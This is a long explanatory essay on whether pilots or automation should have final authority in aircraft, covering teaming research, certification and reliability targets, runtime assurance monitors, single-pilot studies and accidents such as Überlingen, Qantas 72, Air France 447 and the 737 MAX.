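Pilotless designs already divide authority, since people on the ground direct the flight while the aircraft avoids hazards. Some researchers think every aircraft design should start from such a division, and that it is a mistake to look for a single party to put in control. Aerospace America reported that Amy Pritchett, in her 2026 talk, urged engineers to design teams of humans and autonomous systems instead of setting the two against each other. She doubts that anything in aviation is fully autonomous, or should be. Controllers, for example, still limit what an aircraft may do after they clear it for take-off.

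Splitting up the work between people and machines is not enough to make them a team in this sense. Designers often give each task to whichever does it better. Neogi and colleagues object that this leaves out how tasks depend on one another. A computer may be better at managing the speed, the route and the fuel, but a pilot who has given up all three may not know enough about the flight to step in when something goes wrong.

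### Authority without responsibility

Neogi and colleagues describe an "authority–responsibility mismatch", in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, which is itself a task.

One example is an electric aircraft that cruises on its wings and lands on its rotors. Earlier studies found it hard to control during the transition between the two, so designers proposed an automatic hover mode. In one version, the mode engages by itself below a certain speed. The software then has authority to slow the aircraft, but the pilot is still responsible for landing safely. She has less flying to do, but she must keep checking the displays to see whether the mode has engaged and what it is doing.

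The idea predates air taxis. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* reports on a Georgia Tech project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010. The project used mismatches as one of eight measures of how well work is divided in a cockpit. It simulated airliner arrivals under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counted the monitoring that mismatches added.

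A mismatch disappears if one party has both the authority and the responsibility, so the concept might seem to support a single holder after all. But US rules do not let a pilot hand responsibility to a machine, and some of the new aircraft may be unflyable without automatic help. Those who favour teams therefore accept some mismatches and try to make the monitoring manageable. (Whether a pilot deserves blame for an outcome she could not control is a separate question.)

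Pritchett calls human operators "poor monitors", citing a 1951 report for the US National Research Council, but Neogi and colleagues point out that the report described people as poor *passive* monitors. If attention fades mainly because the pilot has nothing to do, designers could give her something to do, rather than treat fading attention as a reason to remove her, as Acubed did.

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, describe a NASA cockpit concept that takes this approach. The automation can fly long stretches, but the pilot has to act at critical points and sometimes fly by hand, even where a computer might do better. The aim is to keep her skilled and aware of the situation in case the automation fails.

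### A day of drone deliveries

Pritchett's group at Penn State studied monitoring by simulating a day of cookie deliveries by drone. Five electric drones flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, and one drone had a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The group modelled the work of everyone involved, including limits on how much each could handle, and added a monitoring task wherever different parties held authority and responsibility. They compared basic, full and extended monitoring by how often each caught the fault and how often it raised a false alarm, and found that none was perfect.

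Accuracy varied with who had which information and when they checked. In slides accompanying the paper, Neogi and colleagues explain that team members know different things, receive different information and check at different times. For example, a maintenance worker might see that a drone's battery is half full but not know how far it will fly next. Half a charge might be enough for a trip across the street but too little for one across town. If she raises the alarm, she will sometimes be wrong, and if she stays quiet, she will sometimes miss a fault. A dispatcher who knows the route but has only this morning's battery reading can make the same mistakes.

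The results also depended on what counted as a correct detection. A monitor can check whether the drone has enough energy for its mission, or whether the drone's progress matches an ideal model. A drone with a weak battery on a very short trip might pass the first check and fail the second.

Monitoring also added to everyone's workload and to the information they had to exchange. When the simulated team got busy, checks came too late to help. Unlike a late delivery, which causes trouble immediately, a missed check usually goes unnoticed because most of the time nothing is wrong. Airlines protect against this through crew resource management, a set of practices for sharing cockpit work that explicitly requires pilots to monitor. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent.

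The simulation covered one fault in one fictional business, so its detection rates would not carry over to an airliner. But even a monitor that never got bored would face the obstacles found in it if given the wrong information. In the earlier comparison between pilots and computers, the share of a computer's mistakes that a pilot would catch, *r*, therefore depends partly on what the designers let her see and when. A low *r* may be a reason to redesign the cockpit before taking away her authority.

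Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study by Julie Adams of Oregon State University with the drone company Wing, in which real pilots supervised drones operating from between 10 and 24 bases. The number of bases made no major difference to the pilots' workload or awareness of the situation. When they had to handle two conflicts with other aircraft, their measured workload was at its lowest but their awareness fell, so a low workload does not necessarily mean that a pilot is keeping up.

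### Unsafe combinations of commands

Monitoring is only one of the ways members of a team interact. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace, where a controller can be a person or a machine. They included formation flying, drone light shows and the F-16's ground collision system. The researchers identified nine kinds of collaborative control. Four of them concern who may command:

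- **Shared authority:** two controllers can give the same command.
- **Transfer of authority:** one controller passes a command to another.
- **Dynamic authority:** the division of authority changes during operation.
- **Dynamic hierarchy:** the controllers' ranking changes.

The other five are keeping the controllers' understanding aligned, coordinating as equals, helping each other close control loops, coping with changes in the team's membership, and coping with changes in its connections.

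Systems not yet in service tended to combine more of these than systems already in use. The researchers warn that the sample is not representative. They found most of the cases while reading about teaming, which probably favoured elaborate designs.

The MIT group extended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangers in such systems. Analysts use STPA to identify contexts in which it would be unsafe for a controller to give a command, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. With the extension, STPA-Teaming, they examine combinations of commands from several controllers in the same way, and look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

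A hypothetical air taxi flies on its wings at speed and on its rotors in a hover. The pilot and the hover software can each slow the aircraft and start the rotors. The danger is that the aircraft becomes too slow for its wings to support it while the rotors are stopped.

1. **List the combinations.** Each of two controllers can give or withhold each of two commands, which makes 2⁴, or 16, combinations.
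2. **Find an unsafe one.** The pilot slows the aircraft but does not start the rotors, and the software gives neither command. As the speed drops, the aircraft loses its lift.
3. **Ask how it could happen.** The pilot expects the software to start the rotors. She does not know that when she moved the stick, the software treated this as a switch to manual control and stopped managing them.
4. **Write a requirement.** The rotors must start below a set speed whoever is flying.

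The danger comes from a transfer of authority that only the pilot or only the software registered, which left a gap in control. Neither one's behaviour looks dangerous on its own, because pilots slow down before every landing and software should leave the controls alone during manual flight.

The analyst must also consider the order of commands, since rotors that start after the aircraft has slowed too much are little help. With *n* controllers and *k* commands each, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations, so three controllers with four commands each already have 4,096. Kopeikin (2024) developed an algorithm that groups combinations to keep the work manageable. When he applied the method to crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones, he found causes of danger that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*,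 applied the method to laser links between aircraft and found flaws in coordination as well as failures of single components.

These are results on paper, and a longer list of possible dangers does not show how many accidents the method would prevent. Neogi and colleagues accept that no design process will find every hazard. STPA-Teaming can identify where the pilot's and the software's commands might conflict, but the designers still have to choose whose command prevails. For example, the air taxi's pilot might see a vehicle on the landing pad and try to climb away while the software keeps slowing towards a hover.

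### What the machine would have to do

Pritchett wants engineers to judge automation by how well it works in a team as well as by its technical performance. According to Aerospace America, she asks for automation that reports what it is doing and why, detects when it is nearing its limits and requests help, adapts to changing goals and conditions, and explains its strategy so that a busy pilot or controller can grasp it quickly. Pritchett thinks an adaptive machine should give the kind of explanation one pilot might give another, such as that she will slow down if they meet turbulence.

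Announcements and explanations would supply some of the information that monitors lacked in her group's simulation. Requests for help would do more, because pilots would no longer have to find every problem themselves, but this is also the hardest of these demands to meet. The Qantas software treated false data as true, so nothing would have triggered a request for help. If a machine detected nine in ten of its own failures, pilots might come to rely on its requests and become worse at catching the failures it missed.

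Software that adapts to a pilot can be difficult to train. Neogi and colleagues describe a project led by Collins Aerospace in which software learned when a pilot wanted alerts about position errors during landing. Its alert rules settled after about 35 trials with scripted responses, and it raised fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different phases of flight. But the outcome was sensitive to the starting values, and the researchers had no principled way to decide when to stop training. A pilot may also find it difficult to predict a system that keeps adjusting to her.

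### Tool or teammate

The FAA insists that automation is a tool, and it warns that the words "assistant" and "teaming" are misleading. A pilot who thinks of the automation as a colleague might expect it to notice smoke in the cabin or question a bad decision, as a human first officer would, even though its designers gave it no means of doing either.

Neogi and colleagues define a team as one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other in working towards a shared goal. They do not claim that machines are people, and they describe the machine as running on an algorithm. They also caution that research on human teams will not transfer directly. Yet part of their account supports the FAA's worry. They note that a machine that seems to act, adapt and learn independently can trigger people's tendency to cooperate socially. That tendency may help a crew work smoothly, but it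 can also lead a pilot to think the software understands more than it does.

Much of this dispute is about whether to call the automation a crew member or a tool. A warning that the autopilot is near its limits is useful whether the pilot calls it a request for help or an alert from a tool. The FAA also wants designers to give pilots the information and controls they need, including for conditions nobody foresaw. SAFEdeck shows how little the label can settle. Schutte and colleagues designed its automation to follow crew resource management as if it were another crew member, but the pilot commands it through the stick and throttle, whose positions always match the commands going to the control surfaces and engines.

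The FAA and Pritchett disagree about design, and changing the vocabulary would not resolve that. The FAA favours simplicity, with fewer modes and behaviour that is "predictable and unambiguous", and suggests that designers might achieve this partly by making some control tasks fully autonomous. This approach reduces the number of hand-overs that can go wrong. Pritchett wants people and machines to depend on each other more closely, which keeps the pilot involved enough to help when an autonomous task fails, but she admits that such systems are harder to design.

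### Disagreements that leave no time to talk

A team still needs a rule for what happens when its members disagree. Airline pilots share the work and are supposed to challenge each other's mistakes, but the captain has the final say. Even if a machine could explain itself perfectly, the team would need such a rule, because explanations take time. The Qantas captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds, which is too short for even a one-sentence spoken explanation.

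Pritchett's example suggests a partial answer, because one pilot tells the other her plan before the turbulence arrives. If a machine announces in advance what it will do near a stall, the pilot can object while there is still time to discuss it. That should reduce last-second conflicts, though it cannot help with unexpected events.

SAFEdeck uses soft protection against dangers such as stalls, terrain and other traffic, so the pilot can overpower it. If she doesn't respond to an alert or take control when prompted, the system broadcasts an emergency signal, plans a route to the nearest acceptable airport and lands. Even then, Schutte and colleagues want her to be able to cancel the takeover. Although the pilot and the automation work as a team, the design gives the pilot final authority for as long as she is able to use it.

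Such a rule would not help on some of the new aircraft. Neogi and colleagues consider an electric aircraft with eight rotors whose flight control system suffers a catastrophic fault, and find it unclear what a pilot could do to recover. They caution designers against relying on the pilot to handle failures that she lacks the time, awareness or skill to deal with.

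## Can a machine be shown to be reliable enough

If a pilot cannot rescue an eight-rotor aircraft from a flight control fault, its designers have to make that fault extremely unlikely. For airliners, the usual target is that any given catastrophic failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours. A machine with the power to overrule an airline pilot could cause such a failure, so its makers would have to show that it met the target.

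### Where one in a billion comes from

NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of slides for a working group on air taxis and similar aircraft, gives the derivation. When regulators wrote the rule, airliners had about one fatal accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators assumed that an airliner has 100 failure conditions that could each be catastrophic, and divided the tenth equally among them:

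10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. It was meant to stop new equipment from raising the accident rate. The figure of 100 failure conditions is a convention. An aircraft with 1,000, each just inside the limit, could crash from system failures alone as often as airliners then crashed from all causes.

For small single-engine aircraft, regulators started from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour when flying on instruments. They again attributed a tenth of those accidents to system failures, but assumed only ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for each condition. That is a thousand times looser than the airliner limit. If 1,000 air taxis each flew 2,000 hours a year and had ten failure conditions exactly at this limit, system failures would cause about 20 crashes a year. NASA nevertheless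 warns that too strict a target could keep air taxis from ever replacing more dangerous kinds of flying.

NASA also warns against treating a design target as a prediction of how safe flying will be. Weather, maintenance and pilots' mistakes cause accidents too. In the slides, personal flying has 1.54 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, about 45 times the corporate rate of 0.034, although the same part of the US design rules covers the aircraft in both groups. Much of that gap presumably comes from who flies the aircraft and how.

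### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to show that a system meets the target is to fly it and count the failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). After a *t*-hour test with no failures, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/*t*.

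For a bound of 10⁻⁹, *t* has to be three billion hours. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to fly that long. All the scheduled airlines in the United States flew about 192 million hours from 2010 to 2020, according to NASA's slides. At that rate, they would need more than 150 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Changing the software would, strictly speaking, mean starting again, because the earlier hours were flown with a different system.

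The small-aircraft figure is achievable, since the same hundred aircraft would fly three million hours in about three and a half years. Records that sound impressive often prove much less. The F-16's ground collision system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, but the same rule, applied to recoveries instead of hours, shows only that it fails less often than about once in 560 recoveries. That is excellent for a system that acts when a pilot is about to die, but far from good enough for one that flies the aircraft all day.

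Simulators can run billions of flight hours cheaply. Those hours count towards the bound only if rare events occur as often in the simulator as in the real world and their effects are reproduced correctly. Billings worried about events that nobody foresaw, which programmers cannot deliberately put into a simulator.

### What regulators accept instead

Engineers can still calculate very low failure rates for hardware. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Copying software does not help in the same way, because both copies contain the same errors and will fail together.

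For software, regulators therefore accept design assurance, which is evidence that engineers worked carefully enough for the danger involved. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes five assurance levels, labeled A to E, for failures that would be catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or of no consequence for safety. At the stricter levels, engineers have to trace each requirement for the aircraft down to requirements for its systems and then to the code. They test the code against the requirements and check that the tests have exercised all of it. They have to explain or remove any code that serves no requirement.

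This work finds many mistakes, but it doesn't measure a failure rate. It also can't make up for a bad requirement, since software can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous.

Pilots have made up for some of these weaknesses. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by engineers at Honeywell and SRI International, points out that current methods rely on automation handing control to a human when something goes wrong, and that fully autonomous functions don't have this fallback.

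### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Software built with machine learning can't be traced from requirements to code in the usual way. For example, the designers of software that finds other aircraft in a camera image can require it to detect a light aircraft two kilometres away, but they cannot write down which patterns of pixels count as a light aircraft. Instead, they train a neural network on labelled images, which adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the network usually gives the right answer. The FAA explains that nobody can trace those weights back to the requirements.

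The usual check that tests have exercised all the code is also useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the effect of each, but the FAA says they may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour.

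The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Developers have to show that their training data are accurate and cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. They test the neural network on separate data, estimate how well it will perform on new inputs, and check that small changes to an image do not change its output. They also have to show that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as on the much more powerful machines used for training.

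According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, the FAA worries that a draft international standard built on similar ideas focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the finished network's errors, its sensitivity to small changes, and the range of inputs its data cover. That is a reasonable demand, but testing can again provide only limited evidence. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test images, the test shows only that it errs on fewer than about three images in a million. Successive pictures of the same approaching aircraft are not independent, so a million of them would provide weaker evidence.

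### What regulators had approved by 2026

The FAA has worked from individual projects towards general rules. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed with Collins on how to show that the network met existing rules. The function is rated level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, and the pilot can ignore its advice. In its roadmap, the FAA suggested that methods for highly critical systems might be ready in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It expected systems that keep learning in flight to take longer, because they continue to change after engineers have checked them.

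EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. The AI assists a person at Level 1, acts under human oversight at Level 2, and may operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules, which are general and cover Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA extended its guidance to Level 3 in June 2026, but only in a draft for comment.

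Neither agency is close to approving learned software for the most dangerous jobs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse machine learning at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing the draft standard, limits the first edition to level C and below, and to networks that stop learning before they enter service. They were aiming to publish that edition in June 2026. A learned system that could override an airline pilot's control of the flight path would almost certainly fall outside these limits, because a wrong command near the ground could destroy the aircraft.

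Certification has taken longer than expected even for a product that only alerts the pilot. PilotEye, from Daedalean and the manufacturer Avidyne, uses a neural network to spot nearby aircraft and birds. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, AOPA still described PilotEye as going through certification with both agencies.

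### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Runtime assurance is the main proposal for using learned software without proving that it is always right. A complex controller, which may contain a neural network, normally flies the aircraft, while a trusted monitor checks how close the aircraft is to a safety boundary. If the aircraft gets too close, a switch transfers control to a simple backup. Engineers can use conventional design assurance for the monitor, the switch and the backup.

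In an example with invented numbers, a delivery drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second must stay out of an airport's airspace. Its backup can only brake at 5 metres per second squared and hover.

1. From top speed, the drone needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop.
2. The monitor checks its position ten times a second, so the drone may travel another 2 metres before the monitor reacts.
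3. The measured position may be wrong by up to 3 metres.
4. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 45 metres from the boundary.

If these figures are right and the drone starts outside the airspace, engineers can prove that it will never enter it, whatever the complex controller commands. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

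The arrangement also makes testing more useful. Suppose the complex controller heads for a fatal boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails once in every million times they are needed. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone crosses the boundary about once in a billion hours. Engineers could establish the controller's rate with about 3,000 failure-free flight hours. They would still have to show that the monitor and backup are very reliable, but those are simple enough to analyse by conventional methods.

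The FAA's roadmap raises three questions about such designs: whether the engineers modeled the danger correctly, why the backup isn't used all the time if it is guaranteed to be safe, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. The second question is easy to answer for the drone, because it can hover safely for a while but can't deliver parcels that way. It is harder to answer for an airliner over the ocean, which cannot stop and wait. Its backup would have to be able to fly for hours and then land, so it would no longer be simple.

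The drone's monitor also checks for only one danger. If a crane goes up on the route and nobody has defined cranes as a hazard, the drone can hit it without coming near the airport boundary. NASA's multi-monitor architecture covers more hazards, but engineers still have to think of each one.

A faulty sensor can defeat a monitor even if it checks for the right hazard. If the drone is 60 metres closer to the airport than its position data indicate, it will already be 15 metres inside the boundary when the monitor switches. The calculation of one crossing in a billion hours also fails if the same bad data can mislead both the controller and the monitor. If bad data dangerously misled both once in ten million hours, that alone would be 100 times the target rate. Separate sensors reduce the risk, provided that the software can tell which one is correct. The Qantas A330 had two working air data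 units, but its computers still acted on data from the faulty third. Its stall protection was in effect a runtime monitor, and it wrongly took control from the captain, who was in the position of the complex controller.

### Who is right when they disagree

Even if engineers solved these problems and showed that a machine makes fewer mistakes than pilots do, this would not be enough to establish that the machine should have final authority. Final authority matters only when the machine and the pilot disagree, and average reliability also includes the many decisions on which they agree.

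In a hypothetical set of 10 million decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, a pilot errs once in 1,000 decisions and a machine once in 10,000, independently of each other. The pilot then makes 10,000 mistakes and the machine 1,000, and both are wrong once. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 9,999 times because of the pilot and 999 times because of the machine. The machine is therefore right in 9,999 of 10,998 disagreements, or about 91%. If the pilot always insisted on her own choice, there would be ten times as many mistakes as if she had left the machine alone.

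Now suppose she overrides the machine only when she has strong evidence that it is wrong, for example when it reports a stall but the airspeed, the view outside and the feel of the aircraft are all normal. She catches 80% of the machine's mistakes this way, and wrongly overrides it once in every 100,000 decisions. Over the same 10 million decisions, she overrides it correctly 800 times and wrongly 100 times, so about 89% of her overrides are right. Total mistakes fall from 1,000 to 300, even though she is ten times less reliable than the machine on average.

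The answer changes if the machine improves and the pilot does not. A machine ten times better would make 100 mistakes. The pilot would correct 80 of them but add 100 of her own, for a total of 120.

| How they settle disagreements | Mistakes in 10 million decisions | Mistakes with a machine ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot always prevails | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The machine always prevails | 1,000 | 100 |
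| The machine prevails unless the pilot has strong evidence | 300 | 120 |

On these numbers, the pilot's selective overrides stop being worthwhile once the machine errs less than once in 80,000 decisions, because *f* × *r* is then below *h*. The pilot has final authority in both the first and third rows but uses it very differently. Giving her the last word therefore does not by itself determine how many people die, and her training and displays matter at least as much.

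Nobody has measured the 80% or the 1 in 100,000 for real crews. Both figures depend on whether the pilot has evidence the machine lacks. If she sees only what its displays show, a false reading will lead to the same wrong action whether she or the machine has final authority.

Conversely, a machine that was worse than pilots on average could still save lives by overriding them, if it did so only when it had strong evidence. The F-16's ground collision system follows this principle by waiting to take over until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

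### Airliners with fewer pilots

Airlines already use a second pilot as a check on the first pilot's mistakes. Manufacturers have asked whether automation and help from the ground could replace that check, and EASA commissioned a study to find out. A team led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, considered two arrangements. In extended minimum-crew operations, one of the two pilots on board would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way.

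According to EASA, the researchers consulted manufacturers, ran surveys and workshops, and carried out experiments in flight simulators. They studied ordinary cruise flight, equipment failures, and how resting on board affects pilots' alertness. They focused mainly on the cruise arrangement and made only a preliminary list of risks for single-pilot flights, because that idea was less developed.

The study ended in June 2025. It found that, with today's cockpits, the cruise arrangement could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. EASA lists five main concerns:

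- **Incapacitation:** the aircraft would need a way to detect that the pilot flying alone had become unable to fly.
- **Fatigue and drowsiness:** she would have no colleague beside her to keep her alert or notice that she was nodding off.
- **Sleep inertia:** a pilot who has just woken up may be too groggy to help in an emergency.
- **Cross-checks:** nobody would be there to catch her mistakes.
- **Physiological needs:** she might have to leave the controls to use the toilet.

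Pilots' groups welcomed the result. One statement, published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, called it "a clear validation" of their concerns. But EASA concluded only that the two arrangements had not been shown to be equally safe, not that one was more dangerous. Two-pilot airliners also set a very high standard. NASA's slides list only 16 deaths in those 192 million hours of US airline flying, so it is very hard to show that a new arrangement is equally safe. Still, the burden of proof belongs with those who want to remove the pilot, because the flights passengers already take have the safer record.

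Pilot incapacitation bears most directly on final authority. In a two-pilot crew, one pilot can take over if the other collapses. With only one pilot, a machine may have to determine whether she is still fit to command, and it could fail to take over from an unconscious pilot or take the aircraft from a healthy one. Pilots rarely collapse, so mistaken takeovers could outnumber justified ones here too.

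Dubois, in the Aviation Week article *Daily Memo*, read the report as a change of position at EASA. The agency says it expected the result and had already made clear that cockpits would have to change first. It has turned to the "Smart Cockpit", with equipment that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert and able to fly. Airlines would first use the equipment with two pilots, and EASA would consider smaller crews only after it had been shown to improve safety with two. A revised European safety plan is due towards the end of 2026 and would apply from 2027.

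Testing the equipment with two pilots is the cautious way to begin. It would show how often the monitor raises a false alarm and whether it notices a drowsy pilot, but it would show less about how a pilot behaves when she knows she is alone in the cockpit.

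## What happened when pilots and machines disagreed

There are no measured rates for real crews, so much of the evidence about disagreements comes from accident investigators, who have used flight recorders to reconstruct some disagreements almost second by second. Six cases between 2002 and 2025 test views on who should have final authority.

### Überlingen: a controller against a collision warning

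On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while guiding a late arrival from a second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

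Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below count down to the collision:

- **50 seconds:** TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- **43 seconds:** The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb, just as they began to descend. It told the Boeing's crew to descend, and the captain did so.
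- **33 seconds:** A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.
- **29 seconds:** The controller repeated his order.
- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not hear them.
- **8 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. They were still descending.

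The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The BFU found that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented it if TCAS had not also told the Boeing's crew to descend. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed it. The crews followed different instructions, and the Boeing's captain then narrowed the gap by obeying a TCAS instruction to descend faster. TCAS can reverse its instructions only when the aircraft are far enough apart in height for the reversal to work, and these two were descending almost level with each other.

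The Tupolev's pilot in command had final authority and used it. ICAO's procedures at the time preserved pilots' "full authority" to decide how to resolve a traffic conflict. His airline's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. Documents also disagreed about who was in command. The airline's named the pilot in the left seat, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat, whom BFU considered to be in command. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes the accident largely to the two airlines' different training, since each crew did what it had learned.

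The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but observed that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". It recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's orders, and ICAO later did so, except when following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. That rule would very probably have saved both aircraft. Always following the controller might also have saved them, but it would have relied on one overloaded person who noticed the danger late.

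### Qantas 72: protection that acted on false data

The Qantas dive in 2008 is a much clearer case of a computer wrongly overruling a pilot. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), shows that the crew had two minutes' warning that something was wrong. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began, and the captain took manual control. The airspeed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady.

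The captain therefore knew that some of the data were false, but he had no reason to think that false data could move the controls. None of the caution messages before the dive indicated a flight control problem. The computers compared three readings of the angle of attack, and if one of the two they normally used suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but if another came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could use the false reading and push the nose down.

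The aircraft lost about 150 feet before it responded to the stick, and 690 feet altogether. Twelve people suffered serious injuries. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

A better override, such as soft protection, might have let the captain reduce the dive but not prevent it. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, and a pilot needs part of that time to react. Some people would probably still have hit the ceiling.

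The crew had a better opportunity in the two minutes before the dive, when they could have tried to shut down the faulty unit if they had known it could affect the flight controls. A second, milder dive came 2 minutes 41 seconds after the first, and again the stick had no effect for at least two seconds. By then the crew knew something was wrong with the controls, but they were working through a stream of fault messages that did not identify the cause. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this fault and redesigned the software.

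### Air France 447: automation that handed back control

Less than eight months later, on 1 June 2009, another A330 received false data over the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France 447. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a set of control rules called "alternate law", according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Under these rules, the computers would no longer stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls.

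The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed rapidly. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the French investigators attributed his excessive control movements to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting. Less than a minute after the disconnection, the aircraft was outside its safe limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the crew did not recover from the stall. AeroSafety World (2012) explains that they may have thought the warning was false, or mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

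The pilots were wrong to disagree with the stall warning, but the warning had a serious flaw. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could bring the warning back and so seem to be causing the problem.

No computer prevented the pilots from recovering. They had all the authority that defenders of human control would give them, but neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigators, lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it among the steps that led to the accident. Handing control to a person when a computer can no longer handle the situation is therefore not necessarily the safe choice.

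Stall protection based only on the angle of attack might have saved this aircraft, but it would still have been vulnerable to the kind of false reading that caused the Qantas dive. A different design could have held a steady pitch and thrust, which does not require a working airspeed reading, while the crew worked out what had happened. Pilots are supposed to do roughly the same under the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

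### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that required a diagnosis

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It acted when the angle of attack seemed too high, and relied on only one of the two sensors that measured that angle. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A pilot could stop it with the trim switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after she released the switch. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic trim from pushing the nose down on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

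On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered the software more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes into the flight, killing 189 people.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used two switches to cut power to the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. So the pilots could override the software permanently, but only if they recognised the problem and remembered the switches.

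Boeing and the FAA then reminded crews about the switches. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used them within a minute of the software's first command. By then the tail was pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was gaining speed with the engines still at take-off thrust. The force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Recorded data indicate that the crew restored electrical power to the trim, after which the software pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

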